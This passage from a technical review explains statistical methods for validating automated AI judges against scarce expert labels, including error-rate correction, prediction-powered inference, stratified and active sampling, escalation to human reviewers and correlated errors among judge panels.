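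Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot, with about 10 violations and 10 acceptable items, and then a split of the remaining labels between the two kinds that makes the interval as short as possible. For the running example, the best split under their variance formula is about 182 acceptable transcripts and 18 violations, which is close to the 188 and 12 that a random draw gives. The evaluator also can't pick transcripts by their true label before an expert has read them. She could plant known violations in the sample, but if these were easier to spot than real ones, the judge would look more sensitive than it is.

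### How closely judges match experts

The range of agreement Kim cites, from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). The figures are weighted kappas, which penalise large gaps between two ratings more than small ones. The study used the experts' median kappa, 0.58, as its standard for high agreement. The agreement between the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the experts exceeded this on 15 of the 21 dimensions, including every one on which the experts agreed well with each other. The judge tended to agree less with the experts on dimensions where they agreed less with each other. The correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67, compared with only 0.17 for crowdworkers.

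This is encouraging, though the comparison slightly favours the judge because the study used the median of the experts' ratings, which is probably a steadier target than any single expert's. The pattern also suggests cheaply checking first whether two experts agree on a dimension. If they can't, the evaluator should expect little from a judge on it and should probably rewrite the rubric before paying for more labels.

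National AI safety institutes have compared automated judges with people in two joint tests. In the first, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), two models answered prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and institute staff labelled the answers in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed most in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, and between 6.7% and 8.9% in Korean, French and Farsi. The other four languages, which included English and Kiswahili, were at 5% or below. The amount of training text in each language would not have predicted this order, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. A low disagreement rate also does not guarantee a good judge. Cantonese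 was among the four lowest, but its test left out the jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them. The Cantonese annotators still reported serious faults in the judge, which accepted encouragement of harmful ideas as long as the answer gave no detailed steps, and ignored regional context.

The judge and the annotators disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. In one case, the user gave a man's name and address, said they had a lock of his hair, and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The answer explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted it because of the warning, while the annotator rejected it because the detail helped the user go ahead. Reasonable experts might disagree about this case, so part of the gap may come from the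 rubric.

A disagreement rate also doesn't show what share of failures a judge misses. Annotators found about a fifth of the answers unacceptable, averaged over the two models. If a judge disagrees with them on 10% of answers and every disagreement is a missed failure, it has caught only about half of the failures. The true gaps may be larger, because annotators recorded their reasons whenever they differed from the judge, so they evidently saw its verdicts at some stage and may have been influenced by them. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing. Most languages had few reviewers. The two models that produced the answers, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are several generations old, and newer judges may do better.

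Judging agents appears to be harder. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test in nine languages in which agents used tools in tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The two automated judges differed from the human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies in the agents' actions. The institutes concluded that such judges can indicate a direction but cannot yet reliably replace people. The dataset was small and violations were common in it, so the figures may not apply to ordinary work. Still, an evaluator of real agents should plan for more disagreement than in the invented example, where the judge and the expert differ on only 6% of transcripts.

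### Choosing which items to label

A small random sample can easily be unrepresentative. Metric Match, a method from Unell and colleagues, uses other AI models to avoid the worst samples. It draws 20 random subsets, each with as many items as the experts can label. For each subset, it calculates how well the judge's scores agree with those of several other models, and compares the result with their agreement on the whole dataset. The experts then label the subset for which the two figures are closest. The method assumes that a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models will also be typical of its agreement with people.

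Tests of this method covered five AI judges and 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of medical texts, with budgets from 5 to 50 labels. Its average error in estimating agreement was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. On one medical dataset, 25 chosen labels did as well as 50 random ones, which saved $1,041.67 at the oncologist's rate quoted earlier.

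The gains are less reliable than those averages suggest. With errors averaged over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, but it won only 53.8% of single trials. An evaluator normally validates a judge once, so the single-trial figure is more relevant. With 5 labels, the method won 57% to 64% of single trials, depending on the measure of agreement. With 50, it won 47% to 53%, about chance level. It probably helps mainly by avoiding an occasional very bad sample.

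There is little reason, then, to use it for 200 labels. It also estimates agreement on rating scales, whereas the correction above needs sensitivity and specificity. Because the program picks the subset, the ordinary interval formulas no longer strictly apply. If all the models share a blind spot, a subset can be typical by their judgments but unusual by an expert's. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper from the same group (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues), compared seven ways of choosing items and reported 41% better precision than random sampling in the best case.

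### Using bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator who can't estimate the error rates precisely may still be willing to set bounds on them. Suppose she is confident that specificity is between 93% and 97% and sensitivity is between 75% and 95%. Putting the extremes into the correction formula gives a violation rate between 3.4% and 9.7%. If any rate above 2% would make a release unacceptable, these bounds are enough to reject it.

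Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, build such limits into a more elaborate method. It finds the combination of violation rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that makes the experts' few labels and the judge's many most probable overall. It considers only error rates within a set range, which stops a handful of odd labels from pulling the estimates towards implausible values.

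The range is calculated from the expert labels. By default it is a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For the 200 labels in the table, it would limit specificity to between about 92% and 96% and sensitivity to between 66% and 90%. The range narrows as experts label more examples.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best similar estimators. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately cut it by up to about 30%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these largest reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels. The invented evaluator's 200 labels would then give the accuracy of 220 or 285. The gains were largest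 when labels were scarcest.

The risk is that a limit is wrong. Shen and colleagues show that if the assumed error rates are fixed and wrong, more labels don't remove the resulting bias, so a method without limits eventually does better. They also show that a mistake about false alarms does the most damage when failures are rare. In the running example, a one-point mistake in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate about 16 times as far as a one-point mistake in sensitivity. Their theory doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the limits and to fit the model, although this worked well in their experiments.

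### When a validation expires

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the material it evaluates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of good and bad items changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an item is good or bad. That is a strong condition, because a judge may detect one agent's violations more reliably than another's, or mistake one agent's writing style for evasion.

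Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the condition on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Two AI judges marked answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Youden's J, the bottom line of the correction, came out as follows:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
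| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' scores, in one case the corrected comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, correcting with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than the raw scores. These judges were poor, and because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and each model's true ones.

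A better judge reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Suppose a second agent also has a true violation rate of 5.9%, but the judge's specificity is two percentage points lower on its transcripts. If the evaluator used the judge's error rates from the first agent's transcripts, they would calculate a rate of 8.3% for the second agent and wrongly conclude that it was less safe.

If only the judge or its prompt changes, she needs no new expert time at first. The experts' labels on the 200 transcripts are still correct, so she can run the new judge on those transcripts and fill in the table again. She can do this only a limited number of times, because a prompt she chose for its good results on those 200 will look better on them than on other transcripts. Rerunning the judge on the same transcripts at intervals also helps her detect unannounced changes. NAAIMES warns that a commercial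 provider may alter how it serves a model, and recommends that evaluators keep the judge's logs and the exact model version and settings.

Evaluators need fresh labels for each new system under test, kind of task or language. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each system, along with the difference between them and its interval. The evaluator should not share error rates between the systems if the interval excludes zero, and sharing may still be unsafe if it includes zero. Mistral Large's maths results differed by 0.12 between the two models, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, so the data could not rule out either equal error rates or a large difference.

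The hypothetical evaluator would have the same problem. Even with 480 acceptable transcripts from each agent, she could measure the difference in the judge's specificity between the two agents only to within about 2.8 points, and a two-point difference is enough to distort the comparison. With fifty random transcripts from the new agent, she could estimate the judge's specificity on that agent to within about six points. That would be enough to detect a judge that had started raising false alarms everywhere, but the sample would contain only about three violations, too few to show whether the judge still catches them.

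## How far can automated scores stretch a fixed number of expert labels?

The error-rate correction gave the evaluator a wider interval than she would have had without the judge. Other methods make better use of the same 200 labels. Some compare the expert's verdict with the judge's score on each labelled transcript, and others use the scores to decide which transcripts experts should read.

### Correcting the judge's average

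*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's average over all items. It then adds the average gap between expert and judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = average judge score on all items + average of (expert label − judge score) on labelled items

If a flag or a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the judge's average over the 10,000 transcripts is 10%. Suppose that in a random sample of 200, experts find 15 violations (7.5%) and the judge flags 26 transcripts (13%). The average gap, expert minus judge, is −5.5 points, so the estimate is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5%. The method is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the gap exactly cancels the judge's bias on average across random samples.

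In this sample, though, the correction went too far. By chance, the sample contained too many flagged transcripts, 13% instead of 10%. The formula subtracts all three of those extra points, although only half of flagged transcripts are violations. A tuned version subtracts only part of the surplus, using a weight λ:

estimate = average expert label + λ × (average judge score on all items − average judge score on labelled items)

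A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the first formula. The best weight is the covariance of scores and labels divided by the variance of the scores. Here it is 0.49, the difference between the violation rates of flagged transcripts (50%) and unflagged ones (1%). The estimate becomes 7.5% − 0.49 × 3 points, or 6.0%, close to the true 5.9%.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* that a correction of this kind reduces variance only if its weight lies between zero and twice the best value. In the running example that range ends at 0.98, so the untuned method, which uses a weight of 1, is slightly less precise than ignoring the judge. They suggest a fixed weight of ½ as a cautious choice. Their experiments used tabular data and image classification instead of AI judges, but the algebra is the same.

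With the best weight and unlimited free scores, the variance is:

variance = (variance of expert labels / number of labels) × (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels. At r = 0.7, the variance falls to 51% of what it would be without the judge, so 100 labels with the judge give the same precision as about 196 without it. The equivalent number is 133 at r = 0.5 and 526 at r = 0.9. In the running example r is 0.62, so 200 labels give the same precision as about 327 without the judge, and the standard error falls from 1.7 points to 1.3.

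### Why the savings rarely exceed a factor of two

Evaluators most need to save expert labels when a system is new and possibly better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the savings are small in this case. If the judge agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good, r² cannot exceed 0.5. They also prove that no unbiased method using only yes-or-no scores and a random sample of labels can beat the tuned correction. Under these conditions, 100 labels combined with judge scores can never give a more precise estimate than 200 labels alone, however many items the judge scores.

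If a judge does better than chance but makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures, r² is at most 0.5. The judge's mistakes are its false alarms plus the failures it misses, and the system's failures are the ones the judge catches plus the ones it misses. Missed failures count in both totals, so the judge must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. At most half of its flags are then right, and r² is never higher than the share of flags that are right when a judge does better than chance.

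The running example is exactly on the boundary, since the judge's 590 mistakes equal the agent's 590 violations.

High agreement with experts doesn't remove the limit. If an agent violates its instructions once in 1,000 transcripts, the judge has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 to offer larger savings, and a judge with 99% agreement is wrong ten times in 1,000. Savings can be larger if judging is much easier than doing the task, for example when a log shows plainly whether the agent deleted a file. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, savings of more than a factor of two were rare and appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since then, but so have the systems under test, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

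### Planning the number of labels

Kim uses the variance formula to plan the size of a two-stage study, with *N* judge scores first and then *n* expert labels. The evaluator first works out how many labels she would need without a judge, *n**. She then solves for *n*:

1/*n** = (1/*N*) × [1 + (*N*/*n* − 1) × (1 − R²)]

R² estimates r², so an R² of 0.70 means a correlation of about 0.84. In Kim's example, an evaluator who has an R² of 0.70 and can score 2,000 items needs only 65 labels to get the precision of 200 (*n**). Scoring more items would help a little, but the number of labels can't fall below *n** × (1 − R²), which is 60.

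Scoring more items automatically saves more expert labels when the scores predict those labels well. If the target is the precision that 100 expert labels would give without automated scores, doubling the scored items from 200 to 400 cuts the labels needed from 33 to 25 when R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when it is 0.1.

The invented evaluator's budget is too small for some purposes. According to the formula, she would need about 533 random labels without the judge, or about 333 with it, to estimate the violation rate to within two points.

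The weak point is R², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. If Kim's evaluator plans on 0.70 and the true value is 0.39, as in the running example, her 65 labels will be equivalent to about 104, not 200. A pilot can easily be wrong by that much when violations are rare. The 200-label table in the previous section gives an R² of 0.38. If the judge had missed four of the twelve violations instead of two, with the same number of flags, R² would have been 0.23. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of values.

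### Using scores to choose the sample

So far the scores have come in after the experts finished a random sample. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator uses them beforehand. She divides the items into groups, or strata, by judge score, has experts label a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by the group's size:

estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of all items × failure rate in the group's labelled sample)

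The simplest plan is to label each group in proportion to its size. For the invented evaluator, that means 20 flagged transcripts and 180 unflagged ones. The sample then always has the right share of flagged transcripts, so that share needs no correction. The standard error is 1.3 points, the same as with the tuned correction.

She can do better by sending more labels where the experts' verdicts vary more. A group in which every transcript is acceptable needs hardly any labels, while a group that is half violations needs many. The best split, which statisticians call *Neyman allocation*, is:

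labels for a group ∝ number of items in the group × standard deviation of expert labels in the group

The standard deviation is 0.5 among flagged transcripts and about 0.1 among unflagged ones. Multiplying each by its group's size (1,000 and 9,000) gives 500 and about 896, so the flagged group should get 72 of the 200 labels and the unflagged group 128. The table compares this split with the alternatives, ignoring small adjustments for the finite number of transcripts.

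| Use of 200 labels | Standard error (points) | Random labels with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 1.7 | 200 |
| Random sample, untuned correction | 1.7 | 194 |
| Random sample, tuned correction | 1.3 | 327 |
| 20 flagged, 180 unflagged | 1.3 | 327 |
| 72 flagged, 128 unflagged | 1.0 | 570 |
| 180 flagged, 20 unflagged | 2.0 | 134 |

The best split does nearly three times as well as ignoring the judge. This is consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which applies when experts label a random sample.

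The unflagged pile gets 128 reviews, even though only one in a hundred of its transcripts is a violation, because it is nine times as large as the flagged pile and a small error in its violation rate has a large effect on the total. Putting 180 reviews on flagged transcripts, as an evaluator might by instinct, gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge.

The best split depends on the violation rates in the two piles, which are part of what she is trying to find out, but she doesn't need to get it exactly right. A split halfway between the proportional and the best one, with 46 flagged and 154 unflagged transcripts, has a standard error of 1.03 points, compared with 0.99 for the best. The halfway split is also safer, because if 3% of the unflagged pile were violations instead of 1%, it would be slightly more precise than a split of 72 flagged and 128 unflagged.

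Uneven allocation helps less when verdicts vary equally in all groups. Kim considers an evaluation with two dimensions, where the judge predicts expert ratings well on one (R² = 0.8) and poorly on the other (R² = 0.3). With 500 scored items on each, matching the precision of 200 labels takes at least 94 labels, 33 on the first dimension and 61 on the second. A single sampling rate for both would take about 101. Across the cases Kim examined, uneven rates saved at most 12.9%, and just over 2% when the two R² values were 0.6 and 0.3.

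### What correction adds after stratification

Since both stratification and correction draw on the judge's scores, an evaluator might hope to add their gains together. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on four datasets that people had already labelled in full:

| Dataset | Items | What people judged | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two answers is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
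| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Which of two answers is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two answers is better | Mistral and Qwen models |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | AutoAIS, an automated scorer |

The team hid the human labels and let each method choose some to reveal, usually a quarter of the total. It repeated this thousands of times and compared the estimates with the result from all the labels, using mean squared error (the average squared difference between the two). The baseline method divided the items into ten groups by score, sampled items to label from each group in proportion to its size, and took the weighted average.

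Most of the benefit came from the grouping. Without it, the error was 7% to 62% higher on the three preference datasets and almost three times as high for one of the AttributedQA systems. Shuffling the scores at random before grouping removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the information in the scores.

Correction added little to this. Even with the best possible weights, which the team computed from the full set of human labels, a linear correction reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the weights from her own labels. When the team did this with a method designed to limit noise, the correction made the preference estimates up to 0.5% worse. For the AttributedQA systems, the results ranged from 2.5% better to 0.4% worse.

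Without score groups, correction reduced the error on the preference datasets by roughly 4% to 38%, depending on the dataset and the type of correction. But once the groups have separated likely good answers from likely bad ones, the scores add little within each group. The running example is an extreme case, because a judge that only flags or doesn't flag gives every transcript in a pile the same score, so there is nothing left to correct after stratification.

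Correction is still the natural choice for labels that already exist, because an evaluator can't stratify a sample after experts have labeled it. An evaluator who hasn't chosen a sample yet can usually stratify it and skip correction. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with five to ten score groups and proportional sampling, and using fewer groups when labels are scarce. On HelpSteer3, dividing each of the four task types into ten score groups spread 100 labels across 40 groups, and 30 of those groups got only two labels each. Five groups per task type worked better.

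### When uneven allocation backfires

Uneven allocation could bring larger gains, but it is also riskier. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to guess where human labels would vary most. Compared with proportional sampling, this reduced error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, with effects ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. Effects on the preference datasets were smaller, from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

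Two AttributedQA systems show why the results differed. For one, people had given every answer in the five lowest-scoring groups the same label, so moving labels out of those groups did not make the estimate worse. For the other, the scores in the top group were close to 1, which implied that nearly all its answers were good, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. But people had accepted only 77% of those answers.

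The judges' overconfidence seems to be the main danger. Making their probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 of 27 cases, while making them less extreme lowered it in 20. That is a good reason to pull any judge-based split towards a proportional one, as the halfway split above does.

An evaluator can also learn the split from a *pilot*, a first batch of labels that shows where verdicts vary, but these labels count toward the same fixed total. If the evaluator in the invented example uses 40 of her 200 labels on a proportional pilot, 36 go to unflagged transcripts, and there is about a 70% chance that none of those is a violation. In that case the pilot would show no variation among unflagged transcripts, and a split based only on the pilot would give them no more labels.

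In the tests on AttributedQA, splits learned from a pilot gave larger errors than splits based on scores alone for all 19 systems. Averaging the two kinds of split gave lower errors than the scores alone for 17 systems, with a typical reduction of about 7%, but on the preference datasets it helped in only one of eight cases. Old labels from similar material can guide the split without a pilot. The invented evaluator's earlier validation sample had 10 violations among 20 flagged transcripts and 2 among 180 unflagged ones. It would have suggested labelling 69 flagged and 131 unflagged transcripts, which is almost exactly the right split.

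The human verdicts in these datasets are mostly about preferences or evidence, while those in the running example are about rare violations in long agent transcripts. The experts also label a quarter of the items, compared with one in fifty in the running example. When failures are rare, splitting the labels well probably helps more, and failures that a confident judge misses probably do more harm.

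### Choosing items one at a time

*Active* methods set a separate probability of expert review for each item, usually higher where the judge seems less certain. Unlike ordinary escalation of doubtful items, they record that probability and use it to correct the estimate. If an item had a one-in-ten chance of review, the gap between its expert label and its judge score counts ten times. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased but can make it unstable. If the judge is confidently wrong about an item with a one-in-a-hundred chance of review, and an expert does review it, that single gap counts a hundred times.

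Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, add prices to the calculation. Their question is how to divide a budget between cheap and expensive ratings when the evaluator can also choose how many items to score. If every item has the same chance of expert review, the best share to send to experts is:

share = √[(judge cost / expert cost) × judge's squared error / (variance of expert labels − judge's squared error)]

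The judge's squared error is the average squared gap between its score and the expert label. If this error is close to or above the variance of the labels, the judge isn't worth using, and experts should label everything.

In the running example, whether the judge is worth using depends on the form of its scores. With raw flags of 0 and 1, the judge's squared error is 0.059 and the variance of the labels is 0.056, so under the formula the evaluator would not use the judge. If the evaluator instead replaces each flag with the violation rate in its pile, 0.5 for flagged transcripts and 0.01 for unflagged ones, the squared error falls to 0.034. Suppose a judge score costs one cent and an expert label costs $42, the price of five minutes of the oncologist's time. The best share of transcripts for her to label is then about 1.9%, very close to her 200 in 10,000, although scoring a long transcript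 may well cost more than a cent.

When the probability of expert review can vary from item to item, the best policy makes it proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which experts review every item. In the running example, this makes a flagged transcript about five times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one, as the 72 and 128 split does. The policy improves on a single review rate only to the extent that the judge's reliability varies between items.

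The formulas require facts that nobody has before the first labels arrive, including the judge's average error and its likely error on each item. This is the *cold-start problem*. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried two ways around it. One was to have the expensive rater label all of the first 200 items and set the policy from those labels. That would use up the invented evaluator's whole budget before she could apply the policy, though the 200 labels would still count towards her estimate.

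The other was to borrow the settings from related data. To estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, the team used comparisons between other models to set the policy. The active method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to reduce the typical error to 5 percentage points. However, the "expensive rater" in this test was itself an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate its verdicts. Experts are unlikely to be as predictable. On AttributedQA, which has human labels, the methods still beat using the expensive rater alone, but choosing items individually did little better than a fixed review rate. The gains were often much larger in the paper's calculations that assumed perfect knowledge of the judge's errors, so better estimates of a judge's uncertainty could make active methods more attractive.

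Other evidence favours simple random selection. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran an earlier active method that uses an equal mix of uncertainty-based and uniform selection. On the post-election survey from the original study, uniform selection alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals. On two other real datasets and one synthetic dataset, its intervals were comparable and often narrower. These experiments did not test expert review of AI agents, but in both settings it is hard to predict where a model will be wrong.

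How good an active method looks depends on what it is compared with. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RobustASI, a recent method, had a lower error than its own uniform version for 18 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. Compared with proportional sampling from ten score groups, its error was lower for only four. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels and exceeded the planned number in about 48% of runs, which is awkward for an evaluator who has booked exactly 200 reviews.

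### Lower error, worse decisions

An estimate with a lower average error can still come with a misleading confidence interval. In the worst split in the table above, the evaluator reads only 20 unflagged transcripts, and there is about an 82% chance that none is a violation. If none is, and half of the flagged ones are, her estimate would be 5.0%. The usual formula would set both the violation rate in the unflagged pile and its uncertainty to zero, giving an interval of about 4.3% to 5.7%, which excludes the true rate of 5.9%.

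Liu and colleagues found milder versions of this throughout their tests. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time for the averaged splits that had reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems, and 75% to 91% of the time for the unmoderated splits learned from a pilot. One cause was a bias, which arose because the pilot's results affected how many more labels each group got and therefore how much the pilot labels counted in the final average. The other was that the estimated margins of error were usually too small, although occasional very large ones raised their average. Fixing the sampling plan in advance avoids the bias, but the margins can still be too small. With 100 labels and a fixed plan based on the judge's confidence, the intervals for one system contained the true value only 86% of the time.

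Allocating labels by the judges' confidence can also make rankings less reliable. At 250 labels per system on AttributedQA, it reduced the error for most systems but identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. At 100 labels per system, it chose the wrong system as best in 14.2% of runs, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

This can happen because a ranking depends on differences:

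variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If experts happen to read unusually hard questions for both systems, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. The covariance term captures this effect. Uneven allocation tends to select different questions for different systems, so less of the sampling error cancels. In the AttributedQA tests, the loss of covariance accounted for about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the differences, but for the winner and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from the systems' individual variances.

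Averaged splits, an adaptive method, found the best system in 99.4% of runs, slightly more often than proportional sampling, but were slightly worse at identifying the top three. An evaluator choosing between two agents should therefore compare sampling plans by how often each would lead her to pick the wrong one, using old labels if she has them. If both agents attempted the same tasks, she will usually learn more about how they differ by having experts read both transcripts for each sampled task, though each pair uses two of her 200 reviews.

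## Should experts review random items or the ones judges disagree on?

Experts should review both random items and items the judges disagree on. Reviewing the disagreements is the fastest way to correct wrong verdicts and find failures, but an evaluator who reviews nothing else cannot estimate how many failures all the judges passed.

### Sending people the doubtful items

Most items are easy, so an expert reviewing random ones would mostly confirm the judge's verdicts. In the running example, an expert would overturn about 100 verdicts in 200 flagged transcripts, but only about 12 in 200 random ones.

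The simplest escalation rule is a confidence threshold. The judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above a set level, and otherwise a person decides. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this rule at Google DeepMind by checking the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid runs that gave this verdict became its confidence. Crowdworkers gave each sentence about 5.5 ratings, and the team scored both the AI rater and the crowdworkers against labels from more careful human raters.

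The AI was more accurate than the crowdworkers overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower:

| Source of the final rating | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

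Replacing the AI's ratings with people's on the 280 doubtful sentences corrected a net total of about 30 sentences. Each net correction took roughly two hours of rating at the crowdworkers' average pace. Doing the same for 280 random sentences would have left about 20 more sentences wrong, because the AI was the better rater on average. So when the judge is usually better than the reviewers, human review helps only if it targets doubtful items.

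The measured gain may be slightly too high, because the team chose the threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the result. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were also on sentences it had rated above the confidence threshold, so even perfect review of the other 280 sentences would not have corrected them.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see beside a doubtful item. Jain and colleagues found that search results and quotations helped when the AI's rating was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. After the crowdworkers had practised, the share of individual ratings they got right working alone rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less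 accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part in that round.

*Learning to defer* is a more elaborate version of the threshold. The system estimates how likely the judge and the person each are to be right about an item, and sends it to the person only if the expected improvement justifies a review. This avoids using an expert's time on items that nobody can judge well. But the system has to learn what the reviewers are good at, and the crowdworkers' improvement shows that such estimates can go out of date.

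### Disagreement within a panel

An evaluator can also run several judges and send experts the items on which the judges disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a good test of this rule. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

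The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and correct on 90.9% of them. They disagreed on the other 681, where their majority vote was correct 63.1% of the time. An expert would therefore find 37 errors in every 100 disputed pairs, compared with 9 in every 100 unanimous ones. About 250 of the panel's 280 errors were on disputed pairs.

That is a strong case for reading disputes first, but disputed pairs made up two-thirds of the test. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so an ordinary evaluation would probably produce fewer disputes. Still, if even a tenth of the hypothetical evaluator's 10,000 transcripts were disputed, she could read only a fifth of the disputed ones. She would need a second rule for choosing among them, such as starting with those where a mistake could do the most harm.

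### Promising a level of agreement

A threshold set by intuition may let through too many bad verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold so that the verdicts the judge keeps agree with people at a promised rate. The procedure starts with human labels on a calibration sample, usually 500 items. It first sets the threshold very high, so that the judge keeps only its most confident verdicts, then counts how often these differ from the human labels and uses that count to calculate an upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate. It lowers the threshold step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and stops before the limit exceeds the disagreement rate the user will accept.

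In a *cascade*, a cheap judge passes the items it does not keep to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and so on. Jung and colleagues used three models, ending with GPT-4, and left the remaining items without a verdict. On pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, they aimed for 85% agreement with people on the pairs the cascade judged, although GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of all pairs. The cascade reached the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions, consistent with the method's guarantee of at least 90%. Picking GPT-4's threshold from the raw disagreement rate, with no confidence limit, reached the target in only 54%.

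The cascade gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs. At that rate, it would leave about 3,700 of the 10,000 transcripts for people. These leftover items are also harder for people to judge. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels per pair. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the pairs the cascade judged, but only 82% did on the pairs it left out. An expert's label on a leftover item is therefore probably less reliable than her label on a random one.

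The guarantee holds only if the calibration sample is drawn at random from the same material as later items. The method passed one test in which it was calibrated on some chatbots' answers and then used on others', but that test didn't cover a new kind of task. The guarantee also assumes that the majority human label is correct, and it applies to the average of all the verdicts kept.

That last condition matters a great deal when failures are rare. The judge that never flags anything, with its 94.1% agreement, could meet a guarantee of 90% agreement while missing every violation. A 99% guarantee would be more useful, but to make it with 90% confidence she would need about 230 labels with no disagreements, more than her budget allows.

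### When judges share their mistakes

All these rules rely on errors coming with lower confidence from the judge or disagreement within the panel. The main objection to targeted review is that judges are often wrong on the same items, with high confidence.

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so a rule that sends only disagreements to a person would miss those pairs.

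The *effective panel size* expresses this overlap as a number of independent judges. Suppose each of *k* judges has an error indicator, which is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. If the indicators have the same variance and every two of them have the same correlation, the variance of their average is:

variance of average = (variance of one judge / *k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation]

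The first part is what independent judges would give. The bracket is the increase due to shared errors, since each judge's errors also vary with those of the *k* − 1 others. A panel of *n* independent judges would have a variance of (variance of one judge / *n*). Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

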